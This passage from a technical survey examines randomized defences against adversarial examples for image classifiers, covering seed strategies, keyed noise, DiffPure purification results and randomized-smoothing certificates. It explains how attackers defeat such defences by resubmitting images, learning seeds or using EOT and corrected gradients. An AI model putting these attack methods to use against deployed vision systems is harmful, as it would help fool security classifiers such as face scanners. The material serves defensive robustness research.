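Suppose 1,000 phones run the defence, and each candidate image fools it under 10% of seeds, independently. If all the phones share one seed, an attacker who owns one of them has to test about ten candidates to find an image that fools all 1,000. If each phone has its own fixed seed, the same image fools about 100 of them, and sending it again changes nothing. If each phone draws a new seed for every input, the image also fools about 100 phones on the first try, but sending it repeatedly eventually fools the rest. A separate fixed seed for each phone limits the damage from both resending an image and reusing it on other phones.

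Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, tested randomized defences deployed as many copies, each with its own seed. They compare this to a security technique that gives each computer a different memory layout, so that an exploit written for one machine fails on another. They took about 35,000 ImageNet photographs that a standard network classified correctly, made adversarial versions with six attacks, and ran them through up to 128 copies of each defence. The defences added noise to the image, to the network's weights, or to both. As the number of copies grew, the share of adversarial images that fooled most or all of them clearly fell. Plain noise on the image worked best overall.

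Some images still fooled nearly every copy, and Potdevin and colleagues expected certain adversarial images to be largely immune to this kind of randomness. They also made all the images against the undefended network. An attacker who used EOT would look for images that work on most copies, so the real benefit of separate seeds is probably smaller than they measured.

### Which errors count

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may try many times, but say they are studying a classifier's expected accuracy, meaning its average performance in the long run. This is the right measure when errors add up and no single one is a disaster. If a spam filter lets through one message in a hundred, it makes little difference to users whether that message was the sender's first attempt or fifth. But if a face scanner unlocks a building, one wrong answer may be enough to let an attacker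 in.

Fresh randomness can even give a lower expected error than a fixed seed when the attacker can practise. Suppose a spammer has many versions of a message, and each has a 10% chance of passing the filter. If the filter uses a shared fixed seed, the spammer tests about ten versions, finds one that passes and sends a million copies, all of which arrive. If the filter makes a fresh draw for each message, the spammer still needs about ten tries for a first success, but only about 100,000 of the million copies arrive.

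*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2020) defines robustness through a game in which the attacker may query the classifier freely while preparing, but may then submit only one candidate per original image for scoring. The game has this limit because changing a few pixels of a successful image usually gives another successful image, which should not count as a separate success. The game favours randomised classifiers because an image that fooled a deterministic classifier during preparation will always fool it again when submitted, while one that fooled a randomised classifier may fail.

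The benefit Sharad and colleagues found from adding noise may disappear if the attacker can resubmit an image. One deterministic defence reduced the number of colour levels in ImageNet photographs, and it classified 30.6% of adversarial images correctly when the attacker knew the network but not the defence. Adding random noise before this step raised the figure to 68.0%, averaged over 200 runs. If the noisy defence had a 68% chance of classifying each image correctly on every submission, allowing five submissions would reduce its accuracy to 15%. The actual loss depends on how the error probability varies between images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Sharad and colleagues plotted this probability for each adversarial image and found that noise moved many values from 0 or 1 to somewhere in between, where resubmitting helps the attacker.

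### Limiting the number of tries

A service can limit the number of attempts. If each attempt fails to beat the defence with probability p = 0.99 and the system locks after three, the defence survives all three 97% of the time. Without changing the defence, the service can also store its answer to each image and return that answer if the same image is sent again, so an attacker gains nothing by resending it. Neither measure is secure on its own, since an attacker may have many accounts and a slightly altered image will not match the stored one.

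Limits also matter because an attacker can learn by repeating a query. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulates an attacker who sends each test input five times to a defender that answers at random. The attacker treats an input as safely "legitimate" only if all five answers agree. This check filtered out the unreliable answers, which misled an attacker who ignored the randomness.

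Randomness added to stop black-box attacks can help an attacker who tries many times. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) describes a defence that randomly changes the model's scores so that attackers cannot use them to estimate gradients. The defence allows some wrong answers as long as their probability stays within a limit K. If K is 1% and an image reaches that limit, submitting it 100 times will produce at least one wrong answer about 63% of the time, even if the attacker has not perturbed the image.

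### Noise from a secret key

Another option is to compute the noise from a secret key k and the image x:

r = G(k, x)

Here G is a pseudo-random function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. An image gets the same noise every time, and that noise is unrelated to the noise for any other image. Sharad and colleagues also generate noise from a key, but they draw a new key for every classification, which makes the noise unpredictable and leaves the defence open to repeated attempts.

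*ADS-C* (2026), a defence against copying a model through its answers, argues for noise that stays fixed for each input. If the noise changes with every query, an attacker can average it away by repeating the query, but repeating a query under fixed noise reveals nothing new. Fixed noise also means that the model always gets certain inputs wrong. *ADS-C* treats this as acceptable partly because finding those inputs would require access to the protected model. This reason does not apply to adversarial examples, because an attacker who submits a picture of a cat already knows the right answer and can tell when the model gets it wrong.

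With keyed noise, unlike a shared fixed draw, an attacker can get an entirely new draw by changing one colour value by one step, and a CIFAR-10 image allows at least 3,072 such changes. If each draw gives the right answer 90% of the time and the attacker submits 20 nearly identical images, the defence has about a 12% chance of getting all 20 right, the same as if the attacker submitted one image 20 times against fresh noise. The developer could compute the noise from a coarser version of the image, so that most tiny changes don't affect the noise, but an attacker could still look for changes that alter the coarse version.

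| Source of the noise | Same image again | Slightly altered image | Successful image on another copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New draw for every query | New chance | New chance | Works some of the time |
| One seed for all copies | Same answer | Same noise, so only the alteration can help | Always works |
| One seed for each copy | Same answer | Same noise, so only the alteration can help | Works on some copies |
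| Secret key and image | Same answer | New chance | Always works if the key is shared |

The key also has to stay secret and be easy to replace, the two conditions Carlini and colleagues set for any secret in a defence. Keyed noise can meet the second condition because a new key does not require a new network. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) uses a secret key to shuffle the pixels before classification. This key is at least as long as the image, so guessing it is infeasible, but it is harder to replace because a new key would normally mean retraining the network. The shuffle is the same for every image, so an adversarial image that succeeds once keeps working until the key changes.

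Defences that rely on fresh randomness must also protect its source. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes attacks on the random number generator behind randomised smoothing. An attacker who changes the shape of the noise distribution can make the defence output the wrong confidence in its prediction without altering the image or the network.

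## What fixing the noise costs in experiments

A fixed seed stops an attacker from gaining by sending the same image again, but it also gives a white-box attacker a fixed function to attack. Researchers measure how much this reduces protection by attacking the same defence twice, once while it uses fresh random draws and once while it uses fixed draws that the attacker knows. The measured loss ranges from almost none to most of the defence's robust accuracy, and the largest losses occur in diffusion purification.

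### Three defences with a fixed seed

Lucas and colleagues ran PGD against the random and fixed-seed versions of three defences on CIFAR-10. They used each defence's published code and the PGD implementation its designers had used.

For randomised smoothing, Lucas and colleagues varied the number of noisy copies that vote on each prediction. The fixed-noise and random-noise versions reached the same robust accuracy at about five copies, far fewer than the hundred in the original method. They attribute the robustness to the voting, not the unpredictability of the noise. But a vote over many fixed draws is close to the exact average, so this result is little evidence of what happens when a developer keeps a single draw.

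The energy-based defence is a better test of a single draw because it can use one noisy copy of an image or several. The random and fixed-seed versions performed almost identically with one, two and five copies at all four perturbation sizes tested. With one copy, there is no vote to make up for the missing randomness, so the noise's unpredictability can't have contributed much to the measured robustness.

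DiffPure, the diffusion defence, did lose robustness when its noise was fixed. Its accuracy under A-PGD, a version of PGD from AutoAttack, was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed seed. Lucas and colleagues also tried versions that cycle through a short list of seeds. Two seeds gave 83%, and three gave the same accuracy as fresh noise. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic cleaning, because 67% is about three quarters of 88%. But the share of images the defence got wrong rose from 12% to 33% with one fixed seed, which does not fit their broader claim that making a defence deterministic leaves its robustness intact.

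A-PGD also barely worked on the random version. DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 88%, and other groups put its accuracy on clean images at 89% to 90%. The result with three seeds is also suspicious. An attacker who knows the three seeds can compute the average over them exactly, so if the attack still fails completely, the attack is probably at fault.

### How diffusion purification works

DiffPure puts a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. A CIFAR-10 image goes through these steps.

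1. Shrink the pixel values slightly and add Gaussian noise to all of them at once:

   xₜ = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

The defence first mixes the image x with noise ε, in proportions set by ᾱ. A neural network then estimates the noise in the image, and the defence subtracts a small part of that estimate and adds a small amount of new noise. It repeats this process about a hundred times in the usual setting, then classifies the result once.

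With the usual settings ᾱ is about 0.90, so the noise in step 1 has a standard deviation of 0.32 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, about five times the largest pixel change that a budget of 8/255 allows. The DiffPure paper argues that this much noise drowns out the attacker's changes, and that the network then recovers something close to the clean image.

Step 3 is optional. The standard sampler, DDPM, includes it, while a faster sampler, DDIM, skips it and is deterministic after step 1. With DDPM, a single CIFAR-10 image uses about 300,000 random numbers. Random resizing, by comparison, had 12,528 possible patterns.

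Lucas and colleagues describe fixing only the noise from step 1. If the noise in step 3 stayed random, the 21-point drop came from removing only part of the randomness, and removing all of it would cause a larger drop.

### DiffPure's falling scores

Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure in 2022 and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. To attack the whole defence, a tester needs the gradient through a hundred passes of a large network, and ordinary backpropagation has to keep all of them in memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving another differential equation. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

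Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a process that removes the same total noise in fewer steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. Using PGD with EOT, they measured 74.38% accuracy under attack with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with their own. AutoAttack left 63.60%, so they recommend PGD with EOT for diffusion defences. BPDA was the weakest attack, leaving 81.45%. It usually treats a purifier as if it returned the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this works acceptably for blurring and JPEG compression but not for diffusion models, which alter even clean images considerably.

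*ADBM* (2024), which proposes a modified purifier, attacked DiffPure using PGD with full gradients and many random draws, and measured a robust accuracy of 45.83%. Two groups that compute the gradient differently have therefore both measured about 46%.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024, last revised 2026) found further faults in the code that earlier attacks relied on. In some of it, rounding made the network run at slightly different time steps in the forward and backward passes. With corrected gradients, only ten attack steps and a single purification, the measured score was 48.05%. *DiffBreak* presents this as a fall from the 62.11% reported in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), but that figure is for a DiffPure with extra training. The unmodified version scored 55.96% in the same paper.

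The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The attacker does not know the draws, except where stated.

| Measured by | Purifier | Attack | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nie and colleagues | DiffPure | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure | PGD with EOT, shortened process | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | DiffPure | PGD with EOT, full gradients | 45.83% |
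| Liu and colleagues | DiffPure | PGD, 20 steps, 10 draws per step | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues | DiffPure | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws per step | 48.93% |
| Liu and colleagues | Smaller DDPM | PGD, 20 steps, 10 draws per step | 47.27% |
| Liu and colleagues | Smaller DDPM | PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws per step | 41.02% |
| Liu and colleagues | Smaller DDPM | PGD, attacker knows all the draws | 16.80% |

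The 16.8% score belongs to a purifier with a smaller network, so it should be compared with 47.27%, though later papers sometimes quote it after 70.64% and 46% as a further score for the same defence. Even the comparison with 47.27% probably overstates the effect of knowing the draws, because a longer attack without this knowledge lowered that score to 41.02%.

The effect is similar on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues trained a purifier whose accuracy fell from 46.92% to 35.31% under the longer attack, with a budget of 4/255. Attacking 1,024 images took about a week on eight graphics cards, which helps explain why weaker attacks are common.

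### Revealing the draws one part at a time

Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether purification protects a classifier by removing the attacker's changes or by being unpredictable. They tested an attacker who has the usual white-box knowledge and also knows some or all of the random numbers that the defence will use on the image. The attacker can then run PGD on exactly the function that will classify the result. In practice, an attacker could get these numbers by learning the seed or state of the random number generator.

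They ran the test on the first 1,024 images of the CIFAR-10 test set with the smaller DDPM purifier.

| What the attacker knows besides the model | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the draws | 47.27% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| The noise added during cleaning | 35.25% |
| All the noise | 16.80% |

Revealing the noise added at the start lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and revealing the noise added during cleaning lowered it by 12. Revealing both lowered it by more than 30 points, more than twice the sum of the separate drops. Hiding either source of noise is enough to keep most of the protection, so a test that fixes only one of them will make randomness look less important than it is.

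The DDIM version adds no noise during cleaning, so an attacker who knows the noise added at the start knows all the randomness in the defence. Against such an attacker, it lost almost all its robustness. This counts against the explanation by DiffPure's designers that the starting noise drowns out the attack. If that were true, both versions should be about equally robust, since they add the same kind of noise at the start.

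Liu and colleagues conclude that randomness is the main source of the robustness and that purifiers are poor at removing adversarial changes. In their experiments, robust accuracy fell by about two thirds, to 16.80%, when the attacker knew the random draws. That is still better than the 0% their classifier scored without a purifier.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a single perturbation can work against many draws of the noise. They fixed 128 sets of noise, revealed all of them to the attacker, and moved each of 128 images one step along the average gradient. This raised the loss only moderately, while a step aimed at one known set raised it sharply. They take this as evidence that no direction works against every draw, and that randomness protects a model even when the attacker knows all the options.

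The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. A single step along an average gradient shows only that this direction is poor. In the earlier example with two networks, the average gradient missed perturbations that worked. The experiment also measured the loss, not the number of errors.

Training can also make the purifier better at removing adversarial changes. Liu and colleagues reshaped adversarial perturbations to resemble Gaussian noise, then trained diffusion models on images containing them. This raised DiffPure's accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76% under the longer attack. It also raised the smaller purifiers' accuracy when the attacker knew all the random draws, so the improvement did not depend only on hiding the noise.

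### What survives when the noise is fixed

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, reached a similar result independently and tried to explain what is left. They divide robust accuracy into two parts:

accuracy with hidden draws = accuracy with fixed, known draws + remainder

The equation is true by definition, since the remainder is whatever is left after subtracting the first part. They call the first part genuine robustness and attribute the remainder to gradient masking.

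A DDPM purifier on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 71.9% under plain PGD, 59.3% under PGD with EOT, and 23.7% when the noise was fixed and known. The paper emphasises the 48-point fall from the plain PGD figure, but EOT is the proper attack when the draws are hidden, and the fall from the EOT figure is 36 points. A stronger attack would probably have reduced that fall further, since 59.3% is well above the 41% to 47% that Liu and colleagues measured for a similar purifier. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 29.5%. Both figures come from BPDA, which works poorly against diffusion models, so the true values could be much lower.

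Liu and Wei found that DDPM purification moved adversarial images further from the clean originals, increasing the average L2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. Structural similarity, a measure closer to human perception, also got worse. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* agrees that purifiers rarely restore the original, and reports that they more often smooth different perturbations into the same direction.

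Most of this movement comes from the noise. When Liu and Wei purified one image many times with fresh noise draws, the results had an average distance of 3.28 from their centre. They then purified many slightly different versions of the image with the same noise draws, and the versions' average distance from their centre shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. So with fixed noise, the purifier moves all the versions a long way, but it moves them together and leaves them closer to one another.

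Liu and Wei measure this effect with a compression rate:

‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖

where f is the purifier with its noise fixed and η is a small random perturbation. A rate of 0.23 means that a perturbation is only 23% as large when it reaches the classifier. They measured the rate and the robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for purifiers with different numbers of steps. The "reverse-only" purifier cleans the image without adding noise to it first.

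| Steps | DDPM: rate | DDPM: accuracy | Reverse-only: rate | Reverse-only: accuracy | DDIM: rate | DDIM: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.1% | 0.46 | 0.6% | 0.64 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.30 | 8.6% | 0.25 | 18.5% | 0.36 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 23.7% | 0.20 | 34.9% | 0.28 | 10.9% |
| 150 | 0.20 | 35.3% | 0.18 | 43.0% | 0.24 | 15.6% |

Stronger compression goes with higher accuracy, and all three purifiers follow roughly the same curve. The curve gets its shape from the classifier. Each image has a smallest perturbation that fools the classifier without a purifier, and the image should still be classified correctly if the attacker's budget, after compression, is below that size. Liu and Wei used this to predict robustness at 100 steps without attacking the purifier, and got 26.0% for DDPM, 40.9% for reverse-only and 10.6% for DDIM.

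The DDIM prediction was very close, but the other two were 2 and 6 points too high. One likely reason is that the compression rate comes from random perturbations, while an attacker can choose directions that the purifier compresses less. Liu and Wei's theory implies that such directions exist. For normally distributed data, one cleaning step of size h multiplies a perturbation by 1 − h/σ², where σ² is the variance of the data in the perturbation's direction. If h is 0.008, a perturbation shrinks to 20% of its size in a direction with variance 0.01, but keeps 99% in a direction with variance 1. Similarly, a diffusion model compresses changes that make an image look unnatural and preserves changes that occur between natural images.

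These results suggest leaving out the initial noise if the developer expects the attacker to know the random draws. At 100 steps, the reverse-only purifier had higher robust accuracy than DDPM (34.9% vs. 23.7%) and higher clean accuracy (87.2% vs. 85.5%). Even a robust accuracy of 43.0% is below the 51.7% that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept under PGD in Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests, although the classifiers and attacks were different.

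### Why the averaged attack misses the best direction

Liu and Wei explain the remainder with a geometric model. Suppose that, near a given image, the classifier's output depends only on movement in one direction, and changes once the image has moved a distance γ that way. A perturbation of length ε moves the image ρε in that direction, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the direction, so it succeeds if ρε is greater than γ. On a sphere of radius ε around the image, the successful perturbations form a cap centred on that direction.

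They tested the model on a CIFAR-10 classifier without a purifier. For each of 1,000 images, they found an adversarial direction with PGD and gradually turned 100 random directions towards it. Accuracy stayed high and then dropped suddenly, as expected at the edge of a cap. On average, it fell from 75% to 25% within about a ninth of the turn.

With a purifier, each set of draws has its own cap. Perturbations made for two different seeds had an average correlation of 0.08. When Liu and Wei made a perturbation for one seed and tested it on another, accuracy was 77.4%, so attacks hardly transfer between seeds. EOT perturbations had a correlation of 0.17 with the best perturbation for the seed used in the test. According to the model, such an attack succeeds only if the distance to the decision boundary is at most 17% of the budget.

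More draws would help the attacker, but only up to a point. Suppose the best directions for any two seeds have a correlation of 0.08, and the attacker averages the directions for several seeds. The correlation of this average with the direction for a new seed is about 0.20 for ten seeds, 0.27 for a hundred, and never more than √0.08, or about 0.28. This calculation treats EOT as an average of finished perturbations, which it isn't. Still, it suggests that an attacker who does not know the draw can't match one who does, however many draws they average.

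Liu and Wei also found that the remainder shrinks as the correlation with the best attack rises. But apart from the fixed-seed attack, whose correlation is 1 by definition, the attacks they tried had correlations of at most about 0.2. Between about 0.2 and 1, the relationship is a prediction of the model that they have not tested.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, also blame the averaging, and propose an attack that concentrates on draws with a shared weakness. But Kassis and colleagues argue that special handling of the draws is unnecessary, because an attacker with accurate gradients can steer the diffusion model itself towards images that the classifier gets wrong. They repeated DiffHammer and the standard attack with their corrected gradients on 256 CIFAR-10 images, purifying each image ten times. When a single wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker, accuracy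 was 10.16% under DiffHammer and 17.19% under the standard attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute this difference to chance, but it amounts to 18 images. When the ten answers were put to a vote, accuracy was 38.28% under DiffHammer and 39.45% under the standard attack, a difference of only three images.

### Voting over several purifications

Taking a vote over several purifications makes the defence more nearly deterministic without fixing one draw. Kassis and colleagues recommend it because a single purification can fail by chance. With ten purifications per image, DiffPure kept 39.45% accuracy, compared with 16.80% and 23.7% for two other purifiers with one known draw. The comparison is rough because the purifiers differed, Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier, and the vote still drew fresh noise. But it is consistent with the result for smoothing, where averaging over draws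 preserved robustness. Voting over ten purifications takes ten times the computation of a single one.

Voting does not make a defence robust if its apparent robustness comes from a faulty gradient in the attack. The purifier MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the attacked image only to guide the cleaning. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%, but Kassis and colleagues found that the original attack had not computed the gradient through this guidance. When the attack included that gradient, robust accuracy was 25.78% with a vote over 128 purifications. Fixing the seed without correcting the gradient would not have exposed the error.

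The vote also failed against a different kind of perturbation. Kassis and colleagues built an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together, because a purifier's noise hides such smooth changes less well than changes to individual pixels. The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10, even with a vote over 128 purifications, and to 0% on ImageNet. It limits LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look to a person, instead of a norm. It can therefore change individual pixels by more than 8/255, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others.

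*TARO* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, ran the same attack on CIFAR-10 with 20 draws per gradient. Accuracy fell to 0.0% both for DiffPure with a newer diffusion model and for a purifier that removes the noise in a single step. TARO's own purifier was substantially more robust, though defences have often looked strong in the papers that introduced them.

### Real or masked?

Liu and colleagues regard the robustness that disappears once the attacker knows the draws as a real benefit of randomness. Liu and Wei call it gradient masking. The identity that Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved for mixtures shows how far each is right. A purifier with fresh noise is a mixture of fixed-seed purifiers, so if the attacker always finds the worst perturbation,

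accuracy with hidden draws = average accuracy with known draws + expected matching penny gap

With perfect attacks, then, Liu and Wei's remainder is the matching penny gap, which measures how often the attacker could fool individual seeds but not all of them with the same perturbation. None of that is masking. Real attacks miss perturbations, so what researchers measure is

remainder = gap + error of the hidden-draw attack − error of the known-draw attack

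where each error is the amount by which an imperfect attack overestimates accuracy. The error for hidden draws is probably larger, because that attack works with noisy gradients. Only this excess is masking, and no experiment so far separates it from the gap.

The gap gives no protection against attackers who can learn the seed. They choose the perturbation after seeing the draw, so the known-draw accuracies apply, which are 16.80% and 23.7% for the two DDPM purifiers. It is right to assume such attackers for software that ships with a fixed seed, and this vulnerability is the main drawback of following the advice of Lucas and colleagues with this kind of defence. Both figures are only upper limits, like any accuracy measured with an attack.

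If the attacker cannot learn the seed and has one attempt, accuracy with hidden draws is the relevant measure. An attacker who has to choose an input before the draw can do no better than maximise the average chance of an error, so EOT has the right objective. This holds even though Liu and Wei describe EOT as a transfer attack, because it optimises an average and is then tested on a single draw. DiffPure's accuracy of about 46% is therefore a fair estimate of what such an attacker faces today, though the fall from 70.64% suggests that better attacks will lower it.

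An attacker who gets more attempts can overcome much of this protection. Using a smaller classifier than in their voting tests, Kassis and colleagues counted an image as safe only if the defence classified it correctly in all 20 purifications, and 30.86% of the images passed. In a stricter test with ten purifications, which checked for errors at every step of the attack, 17.19% passed. Although this is close to the 16.80% for known draws, the attacker in this test never learned a seed and needed only one wrong answer in ten.

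An attacker with unlimited computation but no knowledge of the draws could average over all of them exactly and search every permitted perturbation. Masking would not help the defender against this attacker, so accuracy would exceed the accuracy with known draws only by the gap. The experiments show that this accuracy would be at most 41.02% for the smaller DDPM purifier. They give no useful lower limit, because nobody has proved that any of the 16.80% would survive a perfect attack.

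A stronger version of the 128-draw experiment could narrow the range. The defence would choose at random from a list of seeds known to the attacker, so the attacker could compute the average exactly. The attack would take many steps and, like Dbouk and Shanbhag's ARC, target the seeds one by one as well as together. If accuracy still rose as the list grew, the gap would be the likely cause.

The list of seeds would have to be long. Suppose the best directions for different seeds are at right angles, and each seed's decision boundary lies at 30% of an L2 budget. A perturbation that crosses k boundaries then needs a length of 0.3 × √k times the budget, so a single perturbation can cross at most eleven. It could fool the classifier under every seed on a list of ten, but under only 11% of the seeds on a list of a hundred.

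## Certificates from averaging over noise, sampled and exact

Attacks on a purification defence can only lower the estimate of its robustness, whereas randomised smoothing has a proven minimum. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved how far an attacker must move an image before its most probable label under Gaussian noise can change. The proof applies to the exact average over all possible noise, but if the base classifier is a neural network, a program can only estimate that average by sampling. With some other kinds of noise, it can compute the average exactly.

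### How averaging limits the attacker

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, and let p be the probability that the base network labels a noisy copy of the image x "cat". If p is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier answers "cat" for every image within an L2 distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is about 1.16.

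The proof asks which network with this value of p would be the easiest to fool. Suppose the attacker moves the image by δ, so that the noisy copies centre on x + δ. The network gives a label other than "cat" to 1% of the noisy copies around x, and the worst network would place this 1% where the move makes it most likely. The move multiplies the probability density at a point z by

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ² )

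which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst network therefore answers "cat" up to a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and something else beyond it. To cut off exactly 1% of the noise around x, the boundary has to be σΦ⁻¹(0.99) away. After the move, the probability of "cat" is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

and this stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R. In the example, a move of length 1.0 can lower the probability from 99% to 63%, and a move of 1.16 can lower it to 50%.

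With more than two labels, the formula becomes

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common label and the runner-up. The theorem makes no assumption about the base network, which may even be random itself. It is also tight: for any longer perturbation, some network with the same two probabilities would change its answer. A particular network may be more robust than the formula can show.

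A larger σ allows larger radii, but the noise hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images to reduce this effect and reported these results on ImageNet.

| L2 radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

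An L2 radius of 1.0 lets the attacker change one pixel by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. The L-infinity budgets in most attack experiments allow much larger L2 changes. On a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 8/255 permits an L2 change of up to 1.74. To certify that radius with σ = 0.5, the base network would have to give the same label to 99.975% of the noisy copies. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, even 4/255 permits an L2 change of about 6, twice the largest radius in the table.

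### Estimating the radius from a sample

Cohen and colleagues replace the unknown p with a lower confidence bound. Their procedure takes a failure probability α, usually 0.001, and works as follows.

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the image and pick the most common label.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns that label.
3. Use the count to compute a number that is at most p with probability at least 1 − α.
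4. If this number is above 1/2, return the label and the radius that the number gives. Otherwise, decline to answer.

The label comes from a separate sample because using the same votes to choose a label and to estimate its probability would bias the estimate upwards. The procedure also assumes that a single rival label has all the remaining probability. This shortens the radius when several labels share that probability, but avoids estimating the runner-up's probability.

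If 99,000 of the 100,000 votes are for "cat", the lower bound on p is about 0.989, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.15 instead of 1.16. If all n votes agree, the bound is α^(1/n), because a network with a smaller p would produce n unanimous votes with probability below α. For 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993, so no radius can exceed about 3.8σ, even for a network that always answers "cat". More votes raise this limit very slowly. A radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ requires about 24 million.

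### Whether a small chance of failure matters

The chance that a sampled guarantee is false can be reduced with little loss of certified radius, so it is not a serious weakness, even though an attacker will look for the exceptions. The table shows the largest radius that 100,000 unanimous votes can certify.

| Failure probability α | Largest radius |
| --- | --- |
| One in a thousand | 3.81σ |
| One in a million | 3.64σ |
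| One in a billion | 3.53σ |
| 2⁻¹²⁸, the chance of guessing a 128-bit key | 3.13σ |

A developer can therefore make the failure probability a thousand times smaller without running the network more often, and the largest radius shrinks by less than 5%. For an image with 99,000 votes out of 100,000, the radius shrinks by less than 1%. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy on ImageNet changed little with α.

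The failure probability α applies to each input separately and is taken over the program's noise, not over the choice of image. As long as every certificate uses fresh noise, an attacker can't raise the chance of a false one above α by choosing the image cleverly. But an attacker can request many certificates. At α = 0.001, up to ten in 10,000 may be false on average. If α is one in a billion, the chance of even one false certificate in a million requests is at most 0.1%. A false certificate does harm only if the attacker finds a perturbation within the stated radius that changes the label.

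The amount of computation is a separate and stronger objection. Certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet on a graphics card of the time, so the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would need about 42 hours. A developer who only wants to report certified accuracy needs one such run, but a service that has to certify every image it receives must repeat the sampling for each one. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a critique of certified defences, that the sampling is easy to spread over many processors. This makes each answer faster but does not reduce the total computation.

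Their main criticism, that a certified label can be wrong, applies to exact certificates as much as to sampled ones. If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so much that the classifier labels 95% of its noisy copies "dog", the program will certify "dog" with a radius of 0.82 at σ = 0.5. A classifier that gives every image the same label can be certified on every image. Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can guide an attacker by showing which regions contain no adversarial examples, and they recommend giving certificates only to trusted users.

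A certificate on a received image is still useful if the defender can assume a limit on how far the attacker can move an image. If that limit is 0.5 and the received image has a certified radius above 0.5, the smoothed classifier gives the original image the same label, so the attacker did not cause any error in that label.

### The average and the vote that stands in for it

Certification uses 100,000 noisy copies, but a deployed classifier usually uses far fewer. On ImageNet, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. A small sample can produce the wrong label, so Cohen and colleagues let the program abstain when the vote between the two most common labels is too close. If 100 votes are split between two labels and the allowed failure probability is 0.001, the winner needs at least 67. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the program abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with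 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can increase these figures while staying within the certified radius. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16, and the theorem's worst-case network behaves as follows when it votes over 100 copies.

| Distance moved | Probability of "cat" per copy | Program abstains | Plain majority vote is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% | almost never | almost never |
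| 0.83 | 75% | 3% | less than once in a million |
| 1.00 | 63% | 78% | 0.3% |
| 1.10 | 55% | 99% | 13% |

The exact average gives "cat" in every row, as the certificate guarantees. But a program that always returns the most common label would be wrong 13% of the time at a distance of 1.10, and an attacker who resubmitted the image five times would succeed about half the time. Allowing the program to abstain prevents nearly all these errors, but lets the attacker stop the system from answering.

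Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top label keeps a clear lead. Requiring the probability of "cat" to stay at or above 75%, for instance, gives

R = σ · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(0.75) )

which is 0.83 in the example. Within that distance a vote over 100 copies is reliable, so the developer gives up 29% of the radius for a guarantee that also covers the program in use.

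### Why a known seed voids the certificate

A program that reuses the same 100,000 noise draws for every image is deterministic, but it loses the guarantee. The theorem applies to the average over all noise, and the confidence bound assumes that the program draws its noise independently of the image. An attacker who knows the draws can violate that assumption by choosing an image based on them.

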